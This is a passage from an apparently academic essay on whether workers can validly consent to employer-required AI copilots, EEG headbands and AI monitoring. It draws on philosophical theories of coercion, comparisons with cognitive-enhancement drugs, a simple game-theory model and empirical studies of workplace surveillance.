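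Dougherty uses complaints to explain why some threats invalidate consent. Suppose a bully threatens to smash someone's glasses unless she lets him pinch her, and she agrees. If she complains about the pinch, he can reply that she consented. She can answer that he wronged her by getting her consent with that threat, so her original complaint stands. Dougherty generalises this into his Complaint Principle. Consent is normally invalid if the person gave it only because someone attached a penalty to refusing, if she has a legitimate complaint about the penalty depending on her refusal, and if that complaint concerns its effect on her reasons for refusing. The last condition excludes complaints unrelated to the choice. If a manager announced a headband rule in an insulting email, staff could object to the insult, but it would not invalidate their consent.

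The principle does not depend on the employer's motives. Dougherty imagines a man who knows he will lose control and smash the glasses if he isn't allowed to pinch the victim, and who warns her out of concern for her. His concern does not make her consent any more valid. Likewise, employees' consent is no more valid when their employer regrets dismissing people and only wants them to know the consequences of refusing than when the employer means to frighten them.

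Dougherty's account also allows for cases in which the penalty would be permissible by itself. A blackmailer has an email in which a politician used racist language, and threatens to release it unless the politician agrees to be seen naked. Releasing the email would not be wrong, because the public has an interest in it, but using it to get that agreement is. Similarly, under employment at will, someone could think that the insurer is entitled to end the handler's job tomorrow, but that it would be wrong to use that power to get a device onto her head. Dougherty admits that he cannot fully explain why the blackmailer's condition is wrong, so the handler can argue from the comparison, but the hardest step of her argument remains unproved.

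Her consent may be valid for people other than the employer who made the threat. In another of Dougherty's cases, a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to do it. Dougherty thinks her consent to the bystander is valid, because he is doing what she sincerely wants in circumstances he cannot change. An IT technician who fits the handler's headband at her request is in much the same position, even if her consent to the insurer is invalid. The company that supplies the headband is harder to excuse, because it can partly control the circumstances by declining to sell to employers who dismiss people for refusing.

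Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, reach a different conclusion about the technician because they think consent can be partly valid. They argue that consent given under a severe threat from a third party weakens the duty not to act on someone but doesn't remove it, so whoever acts needs another strong reason, such as protecting the victim from the coercer. The technician may have such a reason, since he is helping the worker keep her job. He still wrongs her a little, and should regret it, because she never fully agreed. Bajaj and Tomlin developed the account for threats of violence, so it might carry less weight when the threat is to a salary.

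This idea does not help an employer that makes the threat itself, because Bajaj and Tomlin treat consent given to one's own coercer as invalid. A haulage firm that threatened to sack drivers who refused a drowsiness detector could not rely on their signatures, and would have to justify the device by the safety of other road users. Bajaj and Tomlin do report that Dougherty, in later work, allowed for partly valid consent where the coercion is minor, so that acting on it wrongs the person less seriously. Penalties for refusing AI tools range from a small fine, like the 200 yuan at MedTech, to dismissal, so a theory that counts consent only as valid or invalid would fit them badly. On Dougherty's later view, an insurer that docked £20 from anyone who refused a headband would wrong those who gave in, though less than if it had threatened their jobs.

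### When the employer loses the right to rely on a yes

Kiener and Patterson also set aside the worker's state of mind, and argue that a party applying improper pressure loses the standing to hold her to the agreement. Someone who signs at gunpoint still weighs her options and decides to sign, so it is a mistake to say she had no will of her own. They take the idea of lost standing from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, who wrote that some wrongful conduct makes a person unfit to acquire a right. They compare such an agreement to a confession under torture, which the police officer cannot use whatever the suspect was thinking when he gave it.

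Kiener and Patterson developed their theory for contract law, but it also gives a moral test for employers. An employer may make legitimate demands related to the job and may dismiss people for legitimate business reasons. If it uses the threat of dismissal to extract concessions unrelated to job performance, it disqualifies itself from holding the worker to the agreement. Their examples are making a worker sign a non-compete clause, give up legal claims or accept less pay for the same work. The worker can then choose to escape the agreement or let it stand. A handler who found that the headband's reminders to take breaks cured her headaches could decide to keep it.

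Another condition is that the worker should have used whatever legal remedies she realistically had before giving in. Kiener and Patterson expect more of an executive with a lawyer than of an hourly worker who cannot afford one.

The test depends heavily on what counts as related to the job. The insurer can correctly say that attention is related to settling claims, but so are the handler's sleep and weekend drinking. If anything that affects performance is related to the job, the test rules out very little. It would rule out more if it distinguished the work an employer pays for from the state of body and mind that produces it, though this distinction would need exceptions, such as for a lorry driver's alertness.

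### The copilot, the monitoring and the headband

Under Nozick's original test, even the instruction to use the copilot is a threat, because the handler used to keep her job without it. This weakens the insurer's case less than it seems to, because an employer that may choose her tools does not need her consent. Wertheimer's first condition for coercion is not met, since dismissing someone who refuses a reasonable instruction after proper training would not violate her rights. Kiener and Patterson would class the demand as related to the job. Zimmerman's account is the least favourable to the insurer, because the handler may strongly prefer her old method and the insurer is taking it away. But he holds only that coercion is wrong unless something outweighs it, and the needs of people waiting months to repair flooded kitchens might outweigh it.

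All of this assumes the copilot remains a tool. If it has in effect replaced her job with a different one, the insurer is threatening to dismiss her for declining a new job.

The monitoring notice covers several things. She has little ground for complaint if the insurer records her claims calls and checks that she has read each file, but much more if she will lose her job for keeping a call to her clinic private. On Dougherty's principle, the same click could be valid consent to the monitoring of her claims work and invalid consent to the rest. She also does not know what the software can infer, which is a separate defect in her consent that theories of duress do not address.

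The insurer could dispute the moral baseline by arguing that she has no right to privacy on a company laptop. If that is right, she loses nothing she was entitled to. On Zimmerman's account, it would then matter whether she could have made the call some other way. An insurer that also bans personal phones from desks has removed that option.

Whether a handler's consent to the headband is valid depends mostly on whether the insurer may dismiss a competent handler for refusing it. If it may not, the main theories all count against her consent. The insurer is proposing to violate her rights, so Wertheimer's first condition holds. She has a legitimate complaint about the penalty, so Dougherty's principle makes her consent invalid. Kiener and Patterson could say that the insurer has disqualified itself, if her brain signals fall outside what the job requires. If the insurer may dismiss her, Nozick's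 later view and Wertheimer's both treat her agreement as binding, however unhappy she is about it. Her remaining argument is Dougherty's, that an employer can wrong someone by using a power it is entitled to as leverage.

If staff took their moral baseline from local law, the Ohio and Leeds offices could therefore receive the same headband instruction and disagree about whether anyone there had validly consented. That is a reason not to use local law as the baseline, because a handler has the same interest in keeping her brain signals private in both places.

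### The reply that workers need the power to agree

Many philosophers and economists think it is a mistake to protect people by disregarding the choices they make under hardship. Gauthier calls this position contractarian because it gives great weight to people's freedom to make agreements. People usually make agreements because they lack something, so if only comfortable people could consent, everyone else would lose a way to improve their situation. Wertheimer gives the example of a patient with gangrene who will probably die unless a surgeon amputates her leg. She has no acceptable alternative, but her consent is plainly valid, and it would be cruel to tell her otherwise. Wertheimer also thought that an unemployed person close to starvation would want others to recognise her consent to an unattractive job.

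There is a serious argument against treating a job applicant's consent as worthless. If she would rather take a job that requires a brain-monitoring headband than stay unemployed, disregarding her consent takes away the option she thought best without giving her a better one. The argument also applies to some existing employees. If an employer can quickly replace an employee who refuses with an applicant who will agree, disregarding the employee's consent may simply cost her the job.

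Gauthier replies that the example of the patient obscures the difference between natural facts and facts that people have arranged. The patient would most like to keep both her life and her leg, but her disease makes that impossible, and no rule about what surgeons may propose could change that. He contrasts her with a mother whose child needs surgery that the state will not pay for, and who must decide whether to become a millionaire's mistress to get the money. The mother would most like her child to have the surgery without that bargain, but a policy prevents it. Gauthier adds that allowing such bargains can entrench the conditions that make people accept them. He cites the philosopher Norman Daniels, who argued that a market in extra pay for dangerous work tends over time to increase the inequality that led people to take such work.

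The handler would most like to keep her job without a headband, and only her insurer's decision prevents this. It is partly a question of fact what would happen if no employer could require one. An insurer with a backlog of claims needs handlers, so it would probably hire them without headbands if compulsory ones were banned. The contractarian reply is therefore weak in her case. It would be much stronger for a remote mine that could not safely run a night shift without alertness monitoring, because a ban might end the jobs. The strength of the reply depends on how badly the employer needs the device, as well as on how badly the worker needs the wage.

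### When she is told, and what else she has

A worker of ten years has usually arranged her life around her job. She has a mortgage based on her salary, knowledge of the firm's systems that no rival will pay for, and perhaps offers she turned down. An applicant can consider the headband requirement before she gives anything up. Nozick's test reflects this difference by treating the proposal to the employee as a threat and the proposal to the applicant as an offer. On Zimmerman's account, the insurer coerces the applicant only if it, or employers generally, have kept her from something better. Dougherty deals mainly with penalties and does not settle what to say about offers, but suggests asking whether the person has a complaint about receiving this one. An applicant asked to wear a headband at a claims desk might have a complaint, for the reason Wertheimer accepted in the sex-for-employment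 case. Employers forbidden to require the headband would still need staff.

Early notice is a good reason to treat the applicant's consent as stronger than the employee's, but it is not conclusive. The applicant may have been out of work for a year, while the employee may have a redundancy payment to fall back on. Employers can also give early notice without naming the equipment, by requiring staff in every new contract to use whatever the firm later introduces. Someone who signed such a contract in 2019 with laptops in mind was technically told at hiring, but it would be hard to maintain that she had agreed to wear an EEG headband.

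Theories differ on how savings and other job offers affect the validity of consent. A handler with a year's salary saved and a standing offer from a rival has a reasonable alternative, so on Wertheimer's conditions her employer cannot coerce her, even with a wrongful threat. Dougherty does not require that the penalty be hard to resist, so her consent is invalid if she gave in only because of a threat she had a legitimate complaint about. But someone with a better offer who stays and wears the headband may well have other reasons. Garnett describes a comparable case, in which a rich traveller pays a customs official a $100 bribe not to seize a necktie that would cost $110 to replace. The official has wronged the traveller and should return the money, but the traveller was never in his power.

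A handler with no savings and no other offer is in her employer's power. On Garnett's account, that is bad for her even if the employer does nothing wrong. On the accounts of Wertheimer, Dougherty, and Kiener and Patterson, her dependence invalidates her consent only if the employer also did something wrong in obtaining it. If dependence alone were enough, she could not validly accept any job.

Two people can sign the same form, and the threat of losing their jobs can undermine one person's consent but not the other's. Wertheimer would ask whether each could have afforded to lose the job, and Dougherty whether each would have signed without the threat. An insurer with four hundred signed forms cannot answer either question by reading them.

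## Pressure from colleagues who already use the tools

Suppose the insurer installs its copilot on every computer and makes it optional, but promotes the handlers who settle the most claims. Within a few months, a colleague who uses it is closing fourteen files a day, while the claims handler, who doesn't, is closing ten. Nobody has threatened her, so theories of threats and offers hardly apply, but she may feel she has no more choice than someone with a written instruction. Ethicists were debating this kind of pressure years before copilots existed, in connection with performance-enhancing drugs.

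### Direct and indirect coercion

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning. By 2008 some healthy people were taking it to stay alert, and others were taking stimulants such as Ritalin and Adderall to concentrate. Jeremy Cole, an operations manager at an aviation company in Denver, took modafinil although he had no sleep disorder. "We're in a competitive world," he told the Canadian magazine Maclean's in *Will employers pressure staff to take brain boosters?* (2008), "it's either sink or swim."

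Writers on enhancement usually distinguish direct from indirect coercion. *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism* (Erler, 2020) counts it as direct coercion when an employer makes enhancement a requirement of the job, even if a manager only hints at the requirement. Coercion is indirect when nobody enforces a requirement and the pressure is a by-product of something else, such as an employer's tendency to hire the most productive applicants. By this definition, MedTech's quota of 200 queries was direct coercion. The "mounting suggestions" that David Durman described at the University of Kentucky are harder to classify, because only hints from leadership could amount to direct coercion. The indirect kind involves no threat, so "coercion" is a loose word for it.

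Erler also distinguishes conditional coercion, where the person has acceptable alternatives, from unconditional coercion, where nobody could reasonably expect her to choose any of the alternatives. Conditional coercion can become unconditional. If another insurer nearby doesn't promote people by output, the handler can apply there. Once every insurer promotes by output, she loses that alternative, even though her own employer has done nothing new.

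Greely and colleagues defended the use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by healthy people in a 2008 *Nature* commentary, *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*. They put the drugs in the same general category as education, good health habits and information technology, and thought competent adults should normally be free to take them. But they wanted policy to prohibit coercion, except in particular occupations where the gain in safety was substantial, and to discourage indirect coercion. Their example of a possible exception was an extremely safe drug that helped surgeons save more patients.

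They gave less detail on how to discourage indirect coercion, and one of their ideas might increase it. Giving every student in an exam free access to the drugs would be fairer to those who can't afford them, but they acknowledged that it would also make abstaining harder. Similarly, an insurer that buys every handler a copilot licence makes access fairer but makes it harder for handlers to avoid using the tool.

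### Appel's proposal and the academies' workshop

Jacob Appel, a bioethicist then at Brown University, wanted legislation before enhancement spread. In *When the boss turns pusher* (2008), he proposed that lawmakers let people enhance themselves but protect those who decline from discrimination by employers and insurers. His model was the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a US law of the same year that bars employers from using genetic information to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. He predicted that employers would eventually require enhancement for employment and promotion, and that ordinary workers "will not have the financial power to resist".

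Appel's model suits direct coercion much better than indirect coercion. An employer can ignore a worker's genes because they rarely have a visible effect on this week's work, but an enhancement is meant to have one. Even if a law forbade the insurer to ask who took modafinil, a handler who took it might settle more claims and get promoted for it. Erler likewise argues that it would be hard to justify barring employers from preferring enhanced workers, since those workers would usually perform better.

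*Human enhancement and the future of work* (2012) came out of a workshop held that March by the Academy of Medical Sciences, British Academy, Royal Academy of Engineering and Royal Society, and does not necessarily represent the academies' views. Participants expected some pressure to come from employers and some from colleagues. They also described a mixture, in which an employer doesn't require enhancement but bases its expectations on what enhanced workers can do. A haulage firm might set drivers' hours by how long a drug keeps them alert, and a driver who refused the drug would have to work the same hours without it. Participants thought the pressure to tolerate demanding work would be greatest for people with the weakest job prospects, and insisted that enhancement was no substitute for better conditions. They also raised the possibility of making enhancement mandatory for people such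 as bus drivers and airline pilots.

The academies cite an online poll by *Nature* that illustrates how people can feel pressure to adopt a practice they oppose. Among respondents, 86% thought healthy children under 16 should be restricted from using cognitive-enhancing drugs, but 33% said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if others at school were taking them. At least 19% gave both answers. Respondents were self-selected, so the figures are weak evidence about parents in general.

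Firms can also put pressure on one another. *The implications of Methylphenidate use by healthy medical students and doctors* gives the example of a transport company that gets its drivers to take a drug for wakefulness. Its lorries go further with fewer stops, so its rivals must adopt the same policy or risk going out of business. Those rivals, under indirect pressure themselves, then directly coerce their own drivers. Lütke makes the same kind of argument for Shopify's mandate.

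In *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace*, Brandt-Rauf and Brandt-Rauf (2026) find that, eighteen years after Appel's proposal, lawmakers have still given much less attention to legal remedies for coerced enhancement than to the privacy of brain data. They add that workers may now feel compelled to enhance themselves to compete with robots and AI agents as well as with each other.

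### Two handlers and one bonus

Two equally good handlers compete for a yearly bonus of 10. The more productive one gets all of it, and they split it if they tie. A handler who uses the copilot is more productive than a colleague who doesn't, but she also takes on a burden equivalent to losing 3, which might represent unpaid evenings spent learning the tool or the loss of work she enjoyed.

| | He does not use it | He uses it |
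|---|---|---|
| **She does not use it** | 5 each | She gets 0, he gets 7 |
| **She uses it** | She gets 7, he gets 0 | 2 each |

Whatever her colleague does, she gains 2 by using the copilot. She gets 7 instead of 5 if he abstains, and 2 instead of 0 if he uses it. He is in the same position, so both use it and each gets 2 when each could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. His use of the copilot reduces what she gets for refusing from 5 to 0, without increasing what she gains by using it.

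The copilot might also make the whole team more productive, and the insurer might share the gain. Suppose the insurer gives every user a pay rise of *g*. If both handlers use the copilot, each gets 2 + *g*, which is more than the 5 each gets when neither uses it only if *g* is more than 3. The size of the bonus does not matter, because each handler gets half of it in both cases. With a rise of 2, each gets 4 and is still worse off than before, however much the insurer and its customers have gained. With a rise of 4, each gets 6, and the pressure to use the copilot has left both better off.

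The burden of using the copilot also differs from person to person. If it is 6 for her and 3 for him, a rise of 4 leaves him with 6 but her with 3. She will use the copilot because refusing would leave her with nothing, though she was better off when nobody used it. He is better off than before, so he could sincerely recommend it to her.

The insurer contributes to this by ranking its staff. If it paid each handler 5 regardless of who was more productive, neither would use the copilot unless the rise was more than 3, so they would adopt it exactly when it benefited them. An employer could reply that ranking rewards effort and that claimants benefit when handlers adopt a faster method sooner. Both may be true, but they are reasons for the insurer to share the gain, since the handlers bear the burden.

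*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) describes a similar problem in its model of how AI affects the market for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. Each academic who employs them does better by escalating the competition, whatever the others do, but when all of them escalate, they end up worse off than if none had.

Workers could agree not to start. Erler describes a proposal by the philosopher Nicole Vincent and the media scholar Emma Jane that people refrain together while they still have a choice. He doubts that enough would join, and the example supports him, since a handler who breaks the agreement gets 7 instead of 5. But the example assumes that the two handlers choose only once. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats delegating work to AI as a prisoner's dilemma among many people, and draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding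 that people cooperate more than such models predict when they deal with each other repeatedly and can talk. Two handlers at neighbouring desks might well keep an agreement, because each would soon notice if the other broke it. Four hundred would find it harder, and applicants for their jobs would not be part of the agreement.

Erler also discusses a proposal to tax enhancement instead of banning it. In the example, a tax of just over 2 on each user would stop both handlers. If the bonus were 100, the tax would have to be more than 47, because half the bonus would depend on keeping up. Erler similarly objects that where enhancement raises their income, people will treat the tax as an investment, so only a very heavy tax would deter them.

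### Learning to read and type

Reading, typing and using email once gave some workers an advantage over others, and people who cannot do them now have far fewer jobs to choose from. Few people think this wrongs anyone. Erler builds his main argument on the case of "Neo-Luddites", who reject most modern technology. He imagines one who wants an academic career but will not use email, and who writes his papers by hand for someone else to type. A university would be kind to accommodate him, but Erler thinks it would not be wrong to turn him down. The pressure to use computers restricts people's freedom, but safer flights and faster medical research outweigh that. If a safe drug brought similar benefits, such as helping tired doctors make fewer mistakes, Erler thinks indirect coercion to take it would be no more objectionable than the pressure to use computers.

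This is a strong argument against treating competitive pressure as wrong in itself, but a weaker reason to accept any particular tool. People who learn to read usually make the effort once, as children, at a school that others fund, and they benefit for life, both at work and outside it. In the example's terms, *g* is far greater than 3. Pressing people to learn to read may therefore seem acceptable because they benefit so much, and a tool that benefited only the employer would not be comparable. Erler's calculation also counts benefits to patients and passengers. These might justify letting the practice spread, but they don't settle whether the workers who bear the burden should share in the benefits.

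Not all the familiar pressures turned out well, either. Erler accepts that mobile phones have left many employees almost constantly reachable and more stressed, and suggests that they negotiate limits with their employers. But an employee who does so may lose a promotion to a colleague who answers messages at ten at night, so negotiating may not remove the pressure from colleagues.

Erler makes several exceptions. He thinks the right to bodily integrity should stop most employers from directly requiring drugs or brain stimulation, except perhaps where lives depend on it. He also objects to indirect coercion when the enhancement is unsafe, has bad effects on someone's life outside work, or helps people adapt to oppressive conditions. One of his examples is a pill that makes people content to work 100 hours a week. Ambitious staff take it first and win the promotions, and the rest follow for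 fear of losing their jobs. He would respond by legally limiting working hours rather than restricting the pill. If a generally safe drug were physically dangerous for a minority, he suggests giving them compensation similar to disability benefits. He would not extend this to people who abstained only out of preference or belief.

### Where copilots differ from drugs

Competition between colleagues works the same way whether the tool is a drug or an AI assistant, and people will use either without being told to. *Human Enhancement Without Organizational Knowledge and by Organizational Order* (Döbler, Carbon and Schaub, 2023) cites a survey of 1,145 surgeons in which 8.9% admitted having used a prescription or illicit drug at least once to enhance their thinking. The figure was around 20% with a questioning method that conceals individual answers. Pressure to perform at work was one of the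 risk factors for such use.

The pressure does not depend on the enhancement working. Erler and Forlini (2020), in *Neuroenhancement*, report that students who used prescription drugs to study did not improve their grades over four years, and that those who abstained improved most. Students who believe the drugs work can still feel they must take them. Better information would relieve that pressure, and it could do the same for copilots that look more useful than they are, but it would not help a handler whose colleague really is faster. Modafinil has not changed since 2008, whereas each new version of a copilot can widen the gap between people who use it and people who don't.

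The comparison is weakest on health. Heavy or long-term use of stimulants can cause addiction, psychosis and, in some cases, sudden death. Modafinil seems safer, but its long-term effects on healthy people are still uncertain. A copilot puts nothing into the body, so any harm to health would have to come through something like stress or a heavier workload. Much of Greely and Erler's case against direct coercion therefore does not apply to copilots, which helps employers who want to require them. It applies better to devices that stimulate the brain by passing a current through the scalp. An EEG headband falls in between, since it is worn on the body but only records.

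An insurance claims handler can easily stop using an AI copilot, while someone dependent on a stimulant may find it very hard to stop. It might be harder for a whole office to go back than for one handler. The economist Brian Arthur argued that each person who adopts a technology can make it more attractive to the next, until everyone is locked in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* applies his work to AI. An insurer that has cut a third of its handlers because the rest work faster with AI cannot easily let the remaining staff return to the old method. Something similar could happen with drugs if a firm set its shifts by what modafinil users could manage, but the firm could restore the old shifts without rebuilding its systems.

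Drugs and copilots also affect the work differently. Erler and Forlini think a student who takes a stimulant and writes a good essay has still written it herself, provided she doesn't hide the drug, unlike one who hires a ghost writer. A copilot that recommends the settlement and drafts the letter is closer to the ghost writer. This matters less in insurance than in an exam, because a claimant wants the right sum and may not care who worked it out. If the copilot is more accurate than the handlers, claimants benefit, and two people with the same damage are more likely to receive the same offer. But an error in the copilot can affect every file, whereas handlers on modafinil would still make separate mistakes.

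Competition between colleagues can make such errors harder to catch. If bonuses depend on the number of files closed, a claims handler who rings a claimant to check a doubtful figure will fall behind one who accepts it.

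## AI monitoring of workers and what they can agree to

The claims handler clicked "I agree" to a notice that a monitoring assistant would analyse all her activity. To understand what she was agreeing to, she would have needed to know what the software records and what her employer can infer from the recordings. Most notices leave out what the employer can infer, which is also what AI has changed most.

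### From a phone call to a score

An insurer can record keystrokes, screenshots, phone calls, transcripts of video meetings and whatever staff type into an AI copilot. Employers could record much of this twenty years ago, but a person had to listen to it or read it. A supervisor with forty handlers might have heard a few calls a month from each, whereas software can now review every call.

Call-scoring systems usually start by transcribing the call with speech-recognition software. A language model then marks the transcript against a list of criteria, such as whether the handler checked the policy number and explained the excess. The system combines the marks into a total and shows it to a supervisor. Tech Times' *You Are Being Watched* (2026) reports that Co-op Legal Services, a British law firm, uses AI from OpenAI to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria. Employees and unions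 have objected to the intensity of the monitoring, while managers say the AI only supports operations.

Some systems act during a worker's conversation with a customer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1331* (2025), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, describes call-centre software that tells workers mid-call to sound happier or more sympathetic. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) reports that Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. It also warns them when a soda fountain is running low.

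Errors can enter at any of these steps. The speech software may write "we can cover that" when the handler said "we can't", or the model may miss an apology because she phrased it unusually. If a model marks each of 50 criteria correctly 95% of the time, it will make an average of 2.5 mistakes per call. Random mistakes largely cancel out over several hundred calls, but systematic ones don't. If the software mishears the handler's accent, it will do so on every call, and scoring more calls will only make her low score look more reliable.

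Accurately timing a worker's tasks can also mislead an employer about why some take longer. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers counted and timed her appointments and then told her to keep them shorter. Duong often worked through interpreters because many of her patients had limited English.

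Inferring a worker's state of mind is riskier than marking what she said. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 400 handlers are close to burning out, and software flags 90% of them but also 10% of the others. It will flag 18 handlers who are close to burning out and 38 who are not, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. That might be tolerable if a flag leads to a kind word from a colleague, but it would be much worse if a manager used it to decide who was ready for promotion.

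The consequences therefore depend on who sees the result and what they may do with it. At Amazon's warehouses, according to documents that workers filed with the US labour regulator, handheld scanners track minutes spent off task, including trips to the toilet. Workers said 30 such minutes in a day could bring a written warning, and 120 could get them fired. The California committee also quotes an investigation by the charity Oxfam, which found that scanner data could lead to automated write-ups for missing production goals. A worker can challenge a mistake in such a record only if she knows it exists and can see it.

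The data may also leave the firm. Bussewitz reports on an investigation by three American universities that found some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies, without clearly disclosing it. A worker who agrees to let her employer check her work has not agreed to this sharing, and her employer may not know about it either.

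### When managers read the copilot's logs

A copilot has to receive a worker's questions to answer them, and the supplier or employer often keeps a copy. The copilot becomes a monitoring tool once a manager, or software acting for one, starts analysing those copies. Until then, it only helps her do her work. Economists studying MedTech's quota analysed its stored queries, and an employer could do the same in an afternoon.

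Prompts can reveal more than keystrokes. A keystroke count shows that the claims handler is typing, but if she asks the copilot three times in a year how the policy treats subsidence, the insurer can see a gap in her knowledge that she might never have mentioned to her supervisor. The copilot's log also shows which recommended settlements she changed, and by how much.

Logging how claims handlers use an AI copilot can be useful to everyone. If twenty handlers have all overridden the copilot's figure for water damage, the figure is probably wrong, and the insurer should want to know. But the same log would let the insurer rank handlers by how many elementary questions they ask. Handlers who suspected this might stop asking and settle claims without the help the insurer is paying for.

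Requiring a handler to use a copilot is therefore separate from having her permission to read its logs. The insurer could keep logs for a month in case of fraud, let managers see totals for the whole office, and require a stated reason before anyone opens one person's questions. None of these limits would change the copilot the handler uses. If the insurer instead treats her use of the tool as agreement to unlimited reading of the logs, it is relying on consent she never gave.

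### Why employers monitor

Employers have reasons to monitor even staff they don't suspect of wrongdoing, such as protecting trade secrets, limiting legal liability, keeping people safe and maintaining productivity. An insurer that holds medical letters and bank details should know if someone downloads four thousand files at midnight. A location device can help rescuers find a worker after an accident. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, also list better planning as a possible benefit.

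An often neglected argument for AI monitoring is that it can be fairer to workers. A supervisor who hears five of a claims handler's three hundred calls may happen to choose ones from her worst afternoon, and may be swayed by liking or disliking her. Software that applies the same criteria to every call removes the luck of which calls are chosen, and a recording can clear her if a claimant falsely says that she promised to pay. A good worker with a hostile supervisor might reasonably prefer the software.

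Each of these reasons supports some recording, but none supports recording everything. Security requires a log of who opened which files, but not monitoring of a handler's tone of voice. Fair appraisal requires recordings of her claims calls, but not her lunchtime message to her sister. Safety is a good reason to use a device that finds someone after a fall, but a poor reason to keep a permanent record of her movements. The safety argument can also be a pretext. The California committee notes that employers such as Amazon often say surveillance is meant to protect workers, while worker groups have complained of high injury rates in Amazon's warehouses.

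### Effects on performance, stress and trust

Employers most often justify monitoring as a way to raise productivity, but the evidence that it does so is weak. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that pooled 70 independent samples. It reports each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

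| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Counterproductive behaviour, which monitoring is supposed to prevent, includes deliberately working slowly and wasting the firm's resources. The effects are small. If an employer monitored half its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that roughly 54% of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others. Many workers could sensibly accept that difference in return for a fairer appraisal. The performance result is more awkward for employers, because it suggests that on average they gained nothing from monitoring.

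Averages can hide differences between workers, though. People tend to do familiar tasks better and unfamiliar ones worse when they are watched, so gains for experienced staff might cancel out losses for new ones. In *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, shorter gaps between electronic assessments were associated with better call quality. Siegel and colleagues also cite an experiment with airline captains, who cut their fuel use most when they had a target.

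How employers use monitoring seems to matter a lot. Where the system gave workers feedback, the correlation with stress was 0.27, compared with −0.02 where it did not. By the same reasoning as before, a correlation of 0.27 would put about 61% of monitored staff above average for stress. Feedback and performance targets were also both associated with lower job satisfaction. Performance was slightly higher with feedback, at 0.05, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. A coaching tool may therefore not be gentler than a surveillance tool, since coaching might improve the handler's calls and also make her more anxious about them.

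Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how monitoring affects workers. In one, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and they had little reason to worry about their scores on a task they would never repeat. Laboratory studies found no link between monitoring and stress, while studies in real workplaces found a correlation of 0.16. But most of the workplace studies compared people at only one time, so the correlation may exist because stressful workplaces are more likely to install monitoring. Half of the studies in the meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, before software could grade the content of every call, so the effects of the newest systems may not be as small.

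There is less evidence on trust. Siegel and colleagues did not pool it, but they suggest that workers who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may retaliate by working less. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that organisations which monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from workers. Research reviewed in *Performance Monitoring, Subordinate’s Felt Trust and Ambidextrous Behavior* found that people also regard monitoring as fairer when they think it is meant to develop them rather than warn them. An employer could act on these findings by telling staff what it records and no longer collecting what it doesn't need.

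### Amellio, an app that nobody had to use

It is harder to test whether workers can agree to monitoring than whether it stresses them. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) asked people to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, a fictional app that collects data through a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells users about their own wellbeing. Using it was optional, but managers encouraged it.

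Fifteen people from ten organisations took part, in the United States, Canada, Britain and India. They included AI developers, managers, lawyers and people with experience of bargaining from a weak position, such as a union organiser. The researchers planned six focus groups of about 90 minutes, but last-minute rescheduling turned one into a one-person interview. Participants saw Amellio's consent form and then discussed three possible improvements: a clearer and more detailed form, a conversation with their manager and an Amellio developer to set boundaries, and a government policy on employees' health data.

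The discussions used FRIES, a definition of consent that the health organisation Planned Parenthood developed for sex. Under it, consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The researchers sorted the obstacles to consent into four groups.

| Obstacle | What participants described | Some of the remedies they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's power | The employer owns the devices, puts profit first and controls wages and, in the US, often health insurance | Outside oversight, stronger regulation, a purpose that benefits workers |
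| The consequences of that power | Workers may not know their rights, dare not negotiate and feel that they must agree | No penalty for refusing, group negotiation, independent advice on rights |
| The risks of the technology | Harmless-looking data can add up to sensitive conclusions, which may be biased or wrong | Evidence that the product works, limits on what the firm collects and keeps |
| The way the technology works | One yes covers everything, and is hard to revisit | Consent to each feature, regular chances to change one's mind |

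The boundary-setting conversation was poorly received. One participant said that going to it would mean "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic and did not want to tell a manager, therefore could not raise their most important objection. This participant also thought managers should not know who had signed up, because that knowledge could change what everyone in the office regarded as normal. To solve this problem, an employer would have to hide refusals from the people who write performance reviews, which a redesigned form cannot do.

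Participants disagreed on some points. One thought it would be coercive to single out an individual but fine to offer the app to all staff. Some doubted that consent should have to be enthusiastic, since people often give up data for a service they want without enthusiasm. That seems right, and few people would be allowed to accept a job if they had to be enthusiastic about it. Participants who built such systems also questioned whether consent to each feature was practical. A model trained on several streams of data may not work properly without one of them, and an app can't report on someone's sleep without sleep data.

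A former charity director could imagine using Amellio responsibly as a benevolent employer. Another participant replied that a benevolent employer could give everyone $500 for a gym membership or a health gadget and never find out how they spent it. A useful test for any wellbeing technology is whether the employer would provide it without seeing the data, as they should be willing to do if their real aim is to benefit workers.

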